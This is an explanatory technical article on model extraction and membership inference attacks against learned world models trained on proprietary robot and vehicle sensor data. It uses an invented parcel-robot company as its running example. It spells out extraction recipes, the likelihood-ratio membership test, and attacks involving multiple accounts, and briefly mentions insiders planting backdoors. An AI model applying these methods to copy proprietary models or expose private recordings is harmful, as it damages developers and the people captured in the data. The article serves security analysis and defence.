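# Model extraction and membership inference against learned world models trained on proprietary sensor data

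## What is a learned world model, and what could an attacker want from it?

A learned world model is a neural network that predicts what the sensors of a robot or vehicle will register next, given what they have registered so far and what the machine does. A robot can use the model to predict the result of an action before taking it, and engineers can train and test driving software inside the predictions instead of on a road. *Efficient World Models with Context-Aware Tokenization* (2024) traces the idea from Dyna, a method Richard Sutton published in 1991, to a 2018 design by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber that joined an image compressor to a recurrent network, which carries a memory from each step to the next.

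Companies that build world models train them on recordings from their own cars and robots. These recordings are expensive to collect and show other people's streets, rooms and faces. An outsider might therefore try to build a copy of a model from its outputs (model extraction) or determine whether a given record was in its training data (membership inference).

Parcelwright, an invented company, has robots that carry parcels inside other people's buildings, including a hospital, a chip factory and a few dozen apartment blocks. Each robot has cameras and a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. Parcelwright stores every trip as a trajectory, a recorded sequence of observations, actions and sometimes rewards. One step of a trajectory is a transition, so a ten-minute trip at five steps a second has 3,000 transitions. The company trains a world model on the stored trips, then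 trains the policy, the function that picks the robot's next action, inside that world model. When the hospital signed up for deliveries, nobody there gave much thought to its corridors and patients becoming training data.

### The parts, and how they learn

The encoder turns raw sensor data into a short vector called the latent state. The dynamics model predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. A decoder turns a latent state back into an image or another sensor reading, and a reward head estimates how well the task is going. Running the dynamics model on its own predictions for several steps produces a rollout.

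Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, give each of these parts its own equation. Their system, DreamerV3, learned more than 150 tasks, from robot locomotion to Minecraft, with a single configuration. Its core is a recurrent state-space model:

$$h_t = f_\phi(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$$

$$z_t \sim q_\phi(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)$$

$$\hat{z}_t \sim p_\phi(\hat{z}_t \mid h_t)$$

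Here $x_t$ is the sensor reading at step $t$, $a_t$ is the action, and $\phi$ stands for all the weights. The sign $\sim$ means that the model samples a value from the distribution on the right. The recurrent state $h_t$ summarizes the past. The encoder produces the latent state $z_t$ from $h_t$ and $x_t$, while the model predicts $\hat{z}_t$, its estimate of the latent state, from $h_t$ alone. The functions $f$ and $p$ together serve as the dynamics model.

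If a Parcelwright robot is waiting for a lift, the summary $h_t$ might record that it called the lift eight seconds ago. The latent state $z_t$ also includes information from the camera image, which shows the doors open, while $\hat{z}_t$ is the model's prediction about the doors without that image. For a rollout, the model drops the encoder and uses $\hat{z}_t$ in place of $z_t$ at each step. Hafner and colleagues show it predicting 45 frames from five frames of context and a list of actions. Three more networks take $(h_t, z_t)$ as input. The decoder reconstructs $x_t$, the reward head predicts the reward $r_t$, and the third network predicts $c_t$, a flag for whether the episode continues.

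Training draws batches of stored trajectories and adjusts $\phi$ to shrink this sum:

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{q_\phi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}} + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}}\big)\Big]$$

Write $m_t$ for the pair $(h_t, z_t)$, $q_t$ for the encoder's distribution over latent states, and $p_t$ for the distribution that the model predicts without the observation. The three losses are then:

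$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} = -\ln p_\phi(x_t \mid m_t) - \ln p_\phi(r_t \mid m_t) - \ln p_\phi(c_t \mid m_t)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}} = \max\big(1, \mathrm{KL}[\,\mathrm{sg}(q_t) \,\|\, p_t\,]\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}} = \max\big(1, \mathrm{KL}[\,q_t \,\|\, \mathrm{sg}(p_t)\,]\big)$$

The first term of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}$ is the reconstruction term, which grows when the decoder cannot rebuild the sensor reading from the latent state. The other two losses use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and equals zero when they match. Both compare the state inferred with the observation to the state predicted without it, but each uses "sg" (stop-gradient) to hold a different side fixed while training adjusts the other. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}}$ moves the prediction towards the inferred state, while $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}}$,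 at a tenth of the weight, makes the inferred state easier to predict. Both losses have a floor of 1 nat (about 1.44 bits), so they stop affecting training once the divergence falls below that value.

Two features of this loss matter for privacy. First, the reconstruction term penalises the latent state for losing any detail in the image, including a face or a name on a door that a delivery robot doesn't need. Hafner and colleagues note that complex 3D scenes contain details unnecessary for control, and they also found that DreamerV3's performance depends mostly on the reconstruction signal and much less on rewards. The signal that contributes most to performance therefore also encourages the model to retain irrelevant detail. Second, training minimises the loss only on the stored trajectories. If the loss ends up lower on those than on similar trips that the company never used, an outsider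 who can measure or estimate the loss has some evidence about which trips were in the training data. How large that gap gets with a fleet's worth of recordings is an empirical question.

In DreamerV3, the policy learns from short rollouts produced by the world model. Each rollout starts from the encoded version of a stored observation and has a prediction horizon of 16 steps. A critic network estimates how much reward will follow, and an actor network, which is the policy, shifts towards actions that raise the estimate. The policy's inputs are latent states, never decoded images. DreamerV3 gathers new experience while it trains, which a company with robots in hospitals mostly cannot allow. Its successor, Dreamer 4, is closer to that company's situation. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap report in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* that it learned to obtain diamonds in Minecraft purely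 from offline data.

Other world models work differently, which changes what an attacker can measure. IRIS, introduced in *Transformers are Sample-Efficient World Models* (Micheli, Alonso and Fleuret, 2022), turns each frame into a handful of discrete tokens and predicts the next tokens one at a time, much as a language model predicts text. It assigns an explicit probability to every token, so anyone who can read those probabilities can use them to score how expected a recording was. Video generators work on continuous latents. In *GAIA-2* (Russell, Hu and colleagues, 2025), built at the driving company Wayve, the encoder compresses 24 frames of 448 by 960 pixels into 384 times fewer numbers, and a network with 8.4 billion parameters learns to turn random noise into the latents of future frames. This design provides no easily computed probability, so an attacker has to measure how well the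 network removes noise from a given clip instead. Yann LeCun's Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA) predicts in latent space and generates no pixels (Parmar, 2026, *Safety, Security, and Cognitive Risks in World Models*), so someone who steals its outputs gets vectors and would have to build a decoder to see anything.

Lidar fits into the same scheme. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (Zeng and Dong, 2026) describes models that project camera and lidar data into one shared latent map seen from above. Parcelwright's model could plausibly take that form.

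### What the recordings hold

Several companies say in their own documents that they train world models on recordings from vehicles or robots. At Wayve, Russell and colleagues used an internal dataset of about 25 million two-second sequences from 2019 to 2024, which is nearly 14,000 hours if none overlap. Their model generates scenes from the UK, the US and Germany. EVMagz, a trade site, reported that the next version, GAIA-3, has 15 billion parameters and was trained on about ten times as much data. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) describes how comma.ai, which makes driver-assistance software, trained a world model on up to 400,000 one-minute segments of driving video with the vehicle's position and orientation. The team then trained a driving policy inside the model and deployed the policy in real cars. In *openpilot Documentation*, the company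 tells users of the software that their devices upload driving data by default, including GPS and road-facing video, and that it trains models on this data. Drivers can turn the upload off, and the driver-facing camera records only if the driver opts in.

1X makes NEO, a humanoid robot for homes. 1X (2025) describes a world model that learns from video frames, robot observations and action trajectories. 1X (2026) describes a later model built on a 14-billion-parameter video generator, which the company trained further on 900 hours of first-person human video and then on 70 hours of robot data. The robot data is mostly tabletop picking and placing, so it may not show the inside of anyone's home. But 1X plans to scale the model up with data from NEO's production run, which could include video from inside customers' homes.

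Waymo is a less clear case. Waymo (2026) presents a world model that produces camera and lidar data and can rerun a recorded drive along a different route. The company built it on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind, and then gave it "specialized post-training" to match the lidar on its cars. Fleet recordings are a natural guess for the post-training data, but Waymo doesn't say so in its announcement. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) does describe a different system, a vision-language model, that the company fine-tuned on its own driving data.

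Recordings like these could expose both personal and commercial information. Uber gathers road data for partners' self-driving systems, and its *data collection* page lists radar, lidar and camera data that is combined with location and time and includes pedestrians. Uber's *Responsibly collecting roadway data* states that the cameras may collect personal data, but that neither Uber nor its partners use it to identify or track anyone. Location and time together reveal routes and habits. Indoor recordings can expose more. *SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security and privacy in robots that run on large pretrained models, lists private environments, identities, preferences and patterns of behaviour among the things a robot can expose. Parmar adds proprietary layouts and confidential operating procedures, which would worry the chip factory on Parcelwright's customer list.

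Coco Robotics is a real company similar to Parcelwright, though its delivery robots work on sidewalks rather than in hospitals. Zhou (2025), in *Scaling Physical AI for Sidewalk Autonomy*, writes that thousands of these robots film city sidewalks every day, and that the company aims to pretrain a navigation model on the video and is rebuilding real places in 3D from it. Zhou doesn't call any of this a world model.

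Many of these systems start from a general model, often a public one, and add private data late, so the secret is whatever the private recordings changed. Goff and colleagues took their image encoder ready-made from Stable Diffusion, an openly available image generator, so an attacker can get it without attacking comma.ai. The driving model in *HelloWorld* (2026), which outputs seven camera views and lidar, starts from Nvidia's Cosmos-Predict2.5 and then learns from a mix of general and fleet video.

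### Three secrets

Parcelwright has three separate things to protect, and people tend to blur them together.

One thing an attacker could want is the model itself, either its weights or just its behaviour. A competitor that could reproduce how the model predicts, or how the policy drives, would skip years of data collection. The value of a copy depends on how useful the original is, which can be unclear. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, treats as an open question how much photorealistic driving video improves planning, as opposed to just supplying extra training data. A working copy of a driving policy would have a more obvious market.

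An attacker may also want to know which recordings the model was trained on. Suppose the hospital ended its contract in March and told Parcelwright to stop using its data. The hospital has its own security footage, or the logs that Parcelwright once handed over, and wants to know whether Parcelwright used those trips to train the model it released in June. Membership inference answers this question. Whoever asks it already has the recording, so they learn only whether the company trained on it. That makes the technique useful for audits as well as attacks. It can also do real damage if a recording's presence in the training data is itself revealing, as with a trajectory that places a particular person on a particular ward.

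The last secret is what the recordings reveal, such as a building's floor plan, the faces of people inside and the machines it contains. An attacker may recover this content without ever obtaining an original recording or knowing which trip a recovered corridor came from. The attack succeeds if it produces a picture or map that matches the real building.

An attack that reveals one secret may not reveal the others. For example, a rival could copy the driving behaviour perfectly and learn nothing about the hospital. But copying the model can help an attacker target the training data, because they can test attacks on a close enough copy without query limits or anyone monitoring the logs.

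### What the attacker can reach

Nearly every result about these attacks depends on what the attacker could see, so the level of access has to travel with the number.

| Access | What the attacker sees | At Parcelwright |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Holding the weights | Latent states, every term of the loss, gradients | Someone copies the files from a stolen robot |
| Querying the encoder or the simulator | Latent states for chosen sensor readings, or predicted frames for chosen actions | A partner pays to test its own software in Parcelwright's simulator |
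| Querying the policy | Actions for chosen observations | A technician puts a robot on a bench and feeds it images |
| Only watching a machine act | Actions in situations that mostly arise by chance | Someone films the robots in a lobby |

Security researchers call the top row white-box access and the two middle rows black-box access. The bottom row is weaker than what most papers mean by black-box, because the observer doesn't choose the inputs, beyond small interventions such as leaving a box in the robot's way, and doesn't see exactly what the robot's sensors register. Gong and colleagues sort the papers they survey by four levels of access (none, black-box, gray-box and white-box) and judge the level for the component under attack. This is sensible because access to the encoder and access to the dynamics model can differ greatly within one product, as comma.ai's borrowed encoder illustrates.

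Parmar offers a scheme made for world models in particular. It lists six assets:

- the observation encoder
- the dynamics model
- the reward and termination heads
- the engine that runs rollouts
- the policy
- a memory store of past episodes and retrieved context

The memory store deserves more attention than it usually gets. If a Parcelwright robot saves a map of each building, a thief who reads the map doesn't need to infer anything. Parmar has no separate entry for the decoder or the stored recordings, but does discuss theft of training data elsewhere in the paper.

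Parmar defines five attacker profiles alongside the assets. The white-box attacker has access to the full stack and wants to manipulate the policy. The grey-box attacker has query access and partial knowledge of the architecture, and wants to extract the model through rollout queries or degrade the policy. The black-box attacker has access only to the input channel, such as the sensors, and tries to induce unsafe behaviour. The insider has access to the training pipeline and data stores, and plants backdoors. The supply-chain attacker tampers with the pretraining data.

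Parmar's scheme needs care when applied to extraction and membership inference. His "black-box" attacker feeds the machine inputs, whereas in work on those attacks the term means that the attacker sees the outputs. A partner who queries Parcelwright's simulator is therefore grey-box to Parmar and black-box to most other authors. The scheme was also designed around sabotage, so none of its five profiles describes an attacker whose goal is to learn about the training data, and the paper's experiments test small malicious changes to sensor input. Parmar infers from attacks on other kinds of model that attackers could recover layouts or biometric data.

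### Scoring a copy

How good is a stolen model? There are two standard answers, and they come apart. Accuracy asks how well the copy does the job. Fidelity asks how closely it matches the original, mistakes included. For a one-step dynamics model $g$ copied from an original $f$, with $s'$ as the state that really followed state $s$ and action $a$, and $d$ as some measure of distance, the two errors are:

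$$\text{accuracy error} = \mathbb{E}\,[\,d(g(s,a),\, s')\,] \qquad \text{fidelity error} = \mathbb{E}\,[\,d(g(s,a),\, f(s,a))\,]$$

Suppose Parcelwright's model wrongly predicts that clean glass doors are open. A copy that gets glass doors right scores higher on accuracy and lower on fidelity. A competitor who wants working robots would prefer that copy, but someone who wants to find situations where Parcelwright's robots crash needs a copy that makes the same mistake. For a policy, accuracy is the success rate at the task, and fidelity is how often the copy picks the same action as the original.

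Both errors are harder to measure for world models than for image classifiers. Each is an average over some set of states, and the choice of states matters because a copy can match the original closely in the corridors where the attacker collected data but poorly in a stairwell. Errors also compound, so a copy that is slightly off at each step can be far off after forty, and a one-step score is little guide to accuracy over a rollout. Comparing latent states number by number is unreliable because two encoders can hold the same information in different coordinates, which would make models that behave identically appear not to match. Where a decoder exists, comparing decoded frames avoids this problem. Since models like DreamerV3 draw their predictions at random, a fair comparison uses distributions of futures rather than single samples.

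### Membership inference as a guessing game

Researchers define membership inference as a game between a challenger and an attacker.

1. The challenger draws a training set from some population of records and trains a model on it.
2. The challenger tosses a fair coin. On heads it picks a member, a record from the training set. On tails it picks a non-member, a fresh record from the same population.
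3. The attacker receives the record, along with the agreed level of access to the model.
4. The attacker guesses heads or tails, or gives a score, where higher means "more likely a member".

Pure guessing wins half the time. Anything reliably above that is leakage.

For robots, it is especially important that members and non-members come from "the same population". If the members are all trips from 2024 and the non-members are all from 2026, an attacker can tell them apart by the new carpet without using the model, so the test doesn't measure what the model leaks. The choice of record matters just as much. Consecutive camera frames are almost identical, so if one transition was in the training set and the next was not, the second is technically a non-member even though the model was trained on nearly the same data. Whole trajectories separate members from non-members more clearly. Whole buildings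 do so even more clearly and are closer to what the hospital wants to know, but there are far fewer of them to test on.

The simplest attack computes the model's loss on the record and labels it a member if the loss is low. This mostly sorts easy recordings from hard ones, because an empty white corridor is easy to predict even if the model never trained on it, and a crowded lobby at shift change is hard to predict even if it did.

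Shadow models fix this. The attacker collects similar data and trains models of its own, knowing exactly what went into each. In the original version, from 2017, the attacker then trained a classifier on the shadow models' outputs to tell members from non-members in general. The likelihood-ratio test, now the usual reference attack, goes record by record. The attacker trains some shadow models with the record $x$ and some without it, notes the score $s(x)$ that each group gives (the loss, say), and fits a bell curve to each group. Then it measures the score from the real target and computes

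$$\Lambda(x) = \frac{p\big(s(x) \mid \text{trained with } x\big)}{p\big(s(x) \mid \text{trained without } x\big)}$$

Suppose that, for one trip through the hospital lobby, shadow models trained without it have an average loss of 2.0, those trained with it average 1.6, and both groups have a standard deviation of 0.2. Parcelwright's model has a loss of 1.5, which is about 20 times as likely under the "with" curve as under the "without" curve. For the white corridor, the two curves coincide, so the ratio stays near 1 and the attacker correctly draws no conclusion. If the curves are correct, no other test on the same score catches more members at a given rate of false alarms (the Neyman–Pearson lemma).

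Shadow models are expensive because each one is another world model, and almost no one who would want to attack such a model can afford to train dozens of networks the size of GAIA-2. The attacker also needs data like the target's, which is hard to get when the target's developer collected it with its own lidar in private buildings. Some cheaper variants need only models trained without the record. Developers often build on public models, which may also help the attacker, because a shadow model then only has to repeat the last stage of training.

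Two measures describe how well a membership inference attack works. The first is AUC, the area under the curve that plots hits against false alarms. It equals the chance that the attack scores a random member above a random non-member, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. AUC averages over all thresholds, so it can be close to 0.5 even when an attack identifies a few records with near certainty, and fairly high when the attack identifies none with confidence. The second measure is the true-positive rate (TPR) at a fixed false-positive rate (FPR), which is the share of members the attack correctly identifies when it wrongly flags a set share of non-members, such as 1%.

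Even at a false-positive rate (FPR) of 1%, most of the records an attack flags can be non-members if members are rare. Suppose an attack catches 20% of members at that rate. In the coin-toss game, where half the records are members, about 95% of its flags are correct. If the hospital instead runs it on 10,000 archived trips, of which Parcelwright used 100, the attack correctly flags 20 and wrongly flags 99, so about five flags in six are wrong. Lowering the FPR to 0.1% reduces the wrong flags to about ten, but the attack might then catch only a handful of the trips Parcelwright used.

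## Can an outsider copy a dynamics model by querying it?

In principle, anyone who can query a dynamics model can collect examples of its predictions and train a copy on them. How closely the copy matches the original depends on the form of the model, what the interface returns and which states the attacker can reach. As of late 2026, no published experiment seems to have copied a world model this way, so the answer has to come from mathematics and from attacks on other kinds of model.

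The attack is ordinary supervised learning in which the original model supplies the labels. Suppose a partner that rents time in Parcelwright's simulator wants to keep a copy of the dynamics model. It would:

1. pick a state $s_i$ and an action $a_i$
2. send both to the simulator and record the predicted next state $f(s_i, a_i)$
3. repeat this $N$ times
4. train its own network $g$ to give the same answers, by minimising

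$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} d\big(g(s_i,a_i),\, f(s_i,a_i)\big)$$

This is the fidelity error, measured on the partner's own queries. Because the labels are the simulator's predictions rather than real outcomes, the copy also learns Parcelwright's mistake about glass doors. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, call a network like $g$ a substitute model. They collected 97 papers on copying a model's behaviour, 47 of which cover attacks on image classifiers, and describe the work on other kinds of model as scattered.

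### The exact case

An attacker can copy a noiseless linear model perfectly. Let the state be a list of $n$ numbers and the action a list of $m$ numbers, and let the model compute

$$s' = As + Ba$$

for two fixed matrices $A$ and $B$. Stack the state and the action into one list $u$ of $n+m$ numbers, so that $s' = [A\;\,B]\,u$. After $n+m$ queries, write the inputs as the columns of a square matrix $U$ and the answers as the columns of a matrix $Y$. Then $Y = [A\;\,B]\,U$. If the queries are independent, meaning that no input is a combination of the others, $U$ has an inverse and

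$$[A\;\,B] = Y\,U^{-1}$$

For a small example, take a trolley in a straight corridor. Its state is a position $p$ and a velocity $v$, and the action is a push $a$. The model's rule is $p' = p + 0.2v$ and $v' = 0.9v + 0.5a$, which the attacker doesn't know. Here $n = 2$ and $m = 1$, so three queries are enough:

| Query $(p, v, a)$ | Answer $(p', v')$ |
| --- | --- |
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (0, 1, 0) | (0.2, 0.9) |
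| (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0.5) |

Each answer is one column of $[A\;\,B]$, so the attacker can assemble the model from the answers without training anything. The copy is exact even in states the attacker never queried, and it stays exact over a rollout of any length. Two queries would leave some combination of position, velocity and push untested, and the attacker could not tell how the model responds to it.

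The recipe assumes that the attacker can set the state. A partner who can choose only the actions sees only the states the simulated robot reaches, so if the robot only ever drives straight, the records contain nothing about turning. Noise is less of an obstacle, since the attacker can average it out with more queries. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (2026) derives query counts for other linear models and reports that equivalent bounds are still missing for many model classes.

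### What a neural network changes

A short list of queries cannot determine how a neural network behaves everywhere. Its predicted response to a push at one position may differ greatly from its prediction two metres away, so the attacker learns only about the states it queried and has to rely on the copy to generalize to the rest. Covering the whole space is infeasible, since trying every combination of ten values per dimension takes a million queries for six state and action dimensions and $10^{30}$ for thirty. In practice, attackers query with realistic data and hope that the copy will only need to work on realistic data.

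The data an attacker starts with matters a great deal. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) reports that the most straightforward way to make a high-fidelity copy is to query the model with data similar to its training data. Poor data makes copying harder, but the survey also describes an attack on an image classifier that succeeded with random data and careful query selection.

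A rival of Parcelwright with its own fleet can send excellent queries because it has thousands of hours of corridor recordings, but it could also train a dynamics model on those recordings directly. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) uses this shortcut as one step of a different attack. The attacker fits a one-step dynamics model to recorded observations and actions without querying the target system. An outsider with no fleet would gain more from a copy but has the worst queries. A rival with a fleet can learn from the simulator only what its own recordings lack, perhaps how a loaded robot behaves on a wet hospital floor, and it has to think to query the simulator about it.

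Most world models also carry a hidden state from step to step. In DreamerV3, each prediction depends on the recurrent summary $h_t$, which an interface may never reveal. The same image of a closed lift can then lead to different predictions, depending on whether the robot called the lift eight seconds ago. To isolate the effect of the call at five steps a second, an attacker has to replay all 40 steps, once with the call and once without. The attacker therefore has to query with whole sequences, and the copy needs its own memory. If the interface accepts and returns the full latent state, including $h_t$, the attacker can fit the copy one step at a time.

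When a world model samples its predictions at random, each query returns only one possible future. If the lift doors open half the time, a copy trained to minimise squared error will predict the average, a pair of half-open doors. The copy therefore has to learn a distribution, and the attacker has to repeat queries to estimate the odds. Estimating a 50% chance with a standard error of five percentage points takes about 100 repeats, and a one-in-a-hundred event takes 100 queries on average to appear once. An interface that returned probabilities, as one built on IRIS could, would spare the attacker most of this work.

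If the interface returns only images, the attacker has to supply its own encoder and decoder. Each query returns a lot of information, since a frame at GAIA-2's resolution has about 430,000 pixels, whereas an image classifier may return a single label. But most of those pixels show paint and lighting, and a copy can reproduce them well while getting the motion of a trolley wrong.

### How one-step errors grow

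A short derivation shows how fast a copy can drift away from the original over a rollout. Start the original $f$ and the copy $g$ in the same state, give both the same actions, and let each run on its own predictions:

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t) \qquad \hat{s}_{t+1} = g(\hat{s}_t, a_t) \qquad \hat{s}_0 = s_0$$

Let $\delta_t = \|\hat{s}_t - s_t\|$ be the gap between the copy's predicted state $\hat{s}_t$ and the original's predicted state $s_t$ after $t$ steps. Its growth depends on the one-step error $e$ and the sensitivity $L$. The one-step error is the largest difference between the two models' predictions when they receive the same state and action. The sensitivity is the largest factor by which the original can multiply the distance between two states in one step. With $L = 1.1$, two states one metre apart lead to next states at most 1.1 metres apart.

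Adding and subtracting $f(\hat{s}_t, a_t)$ splits the new gap into an error that the copy has just made and an older error that the dynamics have carried forward:

$$\delta_{t+1} \le \underbrace{\|g(\hat{s}_t,a_t) - f(\hat{s}_t,a_t)\|}_{\text{at most } e} + \underbrace{\|f(\hat{s}_t,a_t) - f(s_t,a_t)\|}_{\text{at most } L\,\delta_t}$$

The gap starts at zero, so it is at most $e$ after one step, $e + Le$ after two and $e + Le + L^2e$ after three. After $H$ steps,

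$$\delta_H \le e\,(1 + L + \dots + L^{H-1}) = e\,\frac{L^H - 1}{L - 1}$$

If $L$ is exactly 1, the sum is just $eH$.

If $e = 0.01$ metres, the copy is off by at most a centimetre per step. With $L = 1.1$, the bound after 15 steps is $0.01 \times (4.18 - 1)/0.1$, or about 0.32 metres. After 45 steps it is $0.01 \times (72.9 - 1)/0.1$, or about 7.2 metres. For a Parcelwright robot, 45 steps last nine seconds, and an error that large could put the robot in the wrong room.

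| Sensitivity $L$ | Bound after 1 step | After 15 steps | After 45 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 1.0 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| 1.1 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 7.2 |
| 1.2 | 0.01 | 0.72 | 183 |

Every copy in the table has the same one-step error, but the rows differ in $L$, a property of the original model. A one-step comparison doesn't measure $L$, so one-step fidelity is weak evidence of a copied simulator's quality. The horizon matters just as much. DreamerV3 trains its policy on rollouts of about 15 steps, where a copy with $L = 1.1$ might still be usable, but a one-minute test of driving software at Parcelwright's rate takes 300 steps.

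The formula gives an upper bound. Real gaps can be far smaller because errors partly cancel and few models stretch every difference by the full factor at every step. When $L$ is below 1, old errors shrink and the gap never exceeds $e/(1-L)$. Parmar saw an error shrink this way after disturbing the first observation of a small recurrent network with randomly initialised weights. The error was 2.26 times that of a model without memory at the first step, but only 0.02 times by the fifth. That network received a new observation at every step. A variant that ran on its own predictions after the first step also damped the disturbance, but more slowly. Both tests used a single disturbance, whereas a copy makes a new error at every step, so its gap would usually level off above zero.

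In another respect, the formula understates the problem because it assumes that the one-step error stays below $e$ wherever the copy's rollout goes. A rollout that drifts can leave the region the attacker queried, where the error will probably be larger. An attacker who can set the simulator's state can address this by running the original from the states the copy drifted into and training the copy on the resulting predictions too. An attacker who controls only the actions may not be able to reach those states.

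A copy that predicts well on average may still be useless for control. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) describes an experiment by Lambert and colleagues on Cartpole, the textbook task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. Lambert's team changed the last layer of a dynamics model so that control became much worse while the model fitted held-out data as well as before. They did this deliberately and with access to the weights, so the result doesn't show how often a genuine attempt at copying would fail this way. Still, a buyer of a stolen simulator shouldn't rely on a score for predictive fit. A better test would compare the copy with the original over simulations as long as the buyer needs, then check whether a controller built on the copy works.

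### Copying behaviour and recovering weights

Copying a neural network's behaviour is a different goal from recovering its weights, although for the linear model the two are the same. Reordering the units in a hidden layer changes the weight file but not the outputs, so queries can reveal the weights only up to rearrangements of this sort. Two networks with quite different weights can also behave almost identically. *JudgeStealer* (2026) similarly divides attacks on language models into those that extract functionality and those that extract components such as weights or architecture.

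A competitor mostly wants to reproduce the model's behaviour. Exact weights would matter more to someone trying to learn about the training data, because a copy trained on the model's outputs may lack the traces that individual recordings left in the original.

An attacker can recover some small networks exactly by querying them. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues argue that training a copy on a model's outputs has inherent limits on fidelity, and they show how to compute the weights directly. Their method works on networks of rectified linear units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. Such a network is linear inside each of many regions, so the attacker's task within a region is close to recovering a linear model, which can be done exactly. The attacker can then identify individual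 units from the borders between regions.

In the best-known attack on large models, Carlini and colleagues (2024) recovered only the last layer of some commercial language models through their public interfaces, which was feasible because that layer is a linear map. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls complete recovery impractical for models with billions of parameters, and GAIA-2's main network has 8.4 billion. A simulator that returns only sampled frames also does not provide the precise numerical outputs that these methods depend on. Stealing a robot and copying its files would be a better way to get Parcelwright's weights. The survey singles out models on local devices as a particular concern because an attacker may be able to get hold of the hardware.

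### The claim of 80% fidelity

The only specific figure in print for world models comes from Parmar, who writes that attackers can replicate a dynamics model "with approximately 80% fidelity using just a few thousand queries" to the deployed system. He reports no experiment to support this, and he cites a survey by Zhao and colleagues that covers only large language models. The survey contains neither the 80% figure nor a count of a few thousand queries. Zhao and colleagues write that early attacks needed millions of queries and that newer ones are more efficient. Parmar's claim therefore can't be treated as a measurement of world models.

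A fidelity percentage would be hard to interpret for a dynamics model. For a classifier, 80% fidelity means that the copy picks the same label as the original four times out of five. A dynamics model predicts the next state as a list of continuous numbers, so someone first has to decide how close two predictions must be to count as a match. If 80% of single-step predictions matched by that standard, and the mismatches were independent, only about 3.5% of 15-step rollouts would match at every step.

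A few thousand queries could also yield very different amounts of data, depending on what each query returns. If each returns one step, 3,000 queries yield as many transitions as a Parcelwright robot records in ten minutes. That would be plenty for a trolley in a corridor, but tiny next to the 400,000 minutes of driving that comma.ai used. If each returns a 45-frame rollout, 3,000 queries yield 7.5 hours of video at five frames a second. Thousands of queries is less surprising for language models. RAND's *Model Extraction*, a short guide to the attack, describes training a copycat on thousands of input–output pairs and rates the attack's difficulty as low to moderate.

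Nobody seems to have run the missing experiment since. Wang and colleagues surveyed world-model safety in October 2026, drawing on 163 works. They list attacks that poison training data, disturb observations or plant hidden triggers, but none that copies a world model by querying it. They describe the list as representative, not exhaustive, and their subject is unsafe behaviour, so they could have left out a paper on theft. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) name seven families of attack in the summary of their survey, *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI*, and extraction isn't one of them. Interactive video generators, which return new frames in response to a user's actions, would be a natural target, but nobody seems to have published an extraction experiment on those either.

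### Copies of image generators and language models

The closest evidence comes from services that sell generated images and text. In *RAPID*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe how an attacker could copy a text-to-image service. The attacker sends prompts, saves each returned image with its prompt, and trains another image generator on the pairs, often starting from an open-source model. The attacker wants to reproduce how the service follows prompts and the general look of its images, rather than collect particular images. The team proposes a defence that makes the returned images less useful for training, and tests it on four image generators. They assume no limit on the attacker's queries because a leading closed model is worth a large bill.

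The same procedure would apply to Parcelwright's simulator, with a few frames of context and a list of actions in place of the prompt, and a video clip in place of the image. The attacker could again save effort by starting from a public video generator, ideally the one Parcelwright started from. The copy would have to meet a higher standard than a copied image service, which is useful if its pictures look right, because a simulator also has to get the consequences of actions right.

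In *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling*, Diao, Gai and colleagues (2026) trained small "student" models on the outputs of larger "teachers", again to test a defence. Their image student had 31 million parameters and learned from teachers with 125 million and 777 million, through requests spread over 50 accounts. Their language students, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, learned mathematics and coding from a version of Qwen3.5 with 397 billion. The paper also relates the number of queries to the student's generalisation gap, which is the difference between its error on the collected answers and its error on new ones. If an attacker controls $K$ accounts that each send $T$ queries, and the answers are independent, the gap shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{KT}$, so halving it takes about four times as many queries.

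That rate favours attackers with narrow aims. Diao and colleagues note that copying a general assistant takes queries from many domains, whereas an attacker who wants one valuable skill can use every query on it. According to *JudgeStealer*, Birch and colleagues' Model Leeching attack copied ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo's behaviour on a chosen task into a smaller model. Someone copying Parcelwright's simulator could likewise query it only about hospital lifts and ignore apartment blocks.

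According to Diao and colleagues, Anthropic disclosed large extraction campaigns that used many accounts to target its language models' reasoning, tool use and coding abilities. The results of such campaigns are harder to establish, because outsiders rarely know what went into a competitor's training data. Zhao and colleagues describe continuing allegations that some developers used extraction to build models that reportedly match leading commercial ones at much lower cost, but they acknowledge that some of these claims are disputed.

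Success in copying models' mathematics and coding abilities may not carry over to world models. The developer of a student model can run the teacher's code or check its arithmetic, and discard wrong answers before training. An outsider who receives a predicted view of a hospital corridor can't compare it with the real corridor, so the errors stay in the training set.

An attacker can hide among a public chatbot's other users, but Parcelwright's simulator has only a few partners, all under contract, so invented accounts would stand out. But a partner testing driving software there routinely runs thousands of simulated hours, and the logs of an extraction attempt might look much like those of an honest test.

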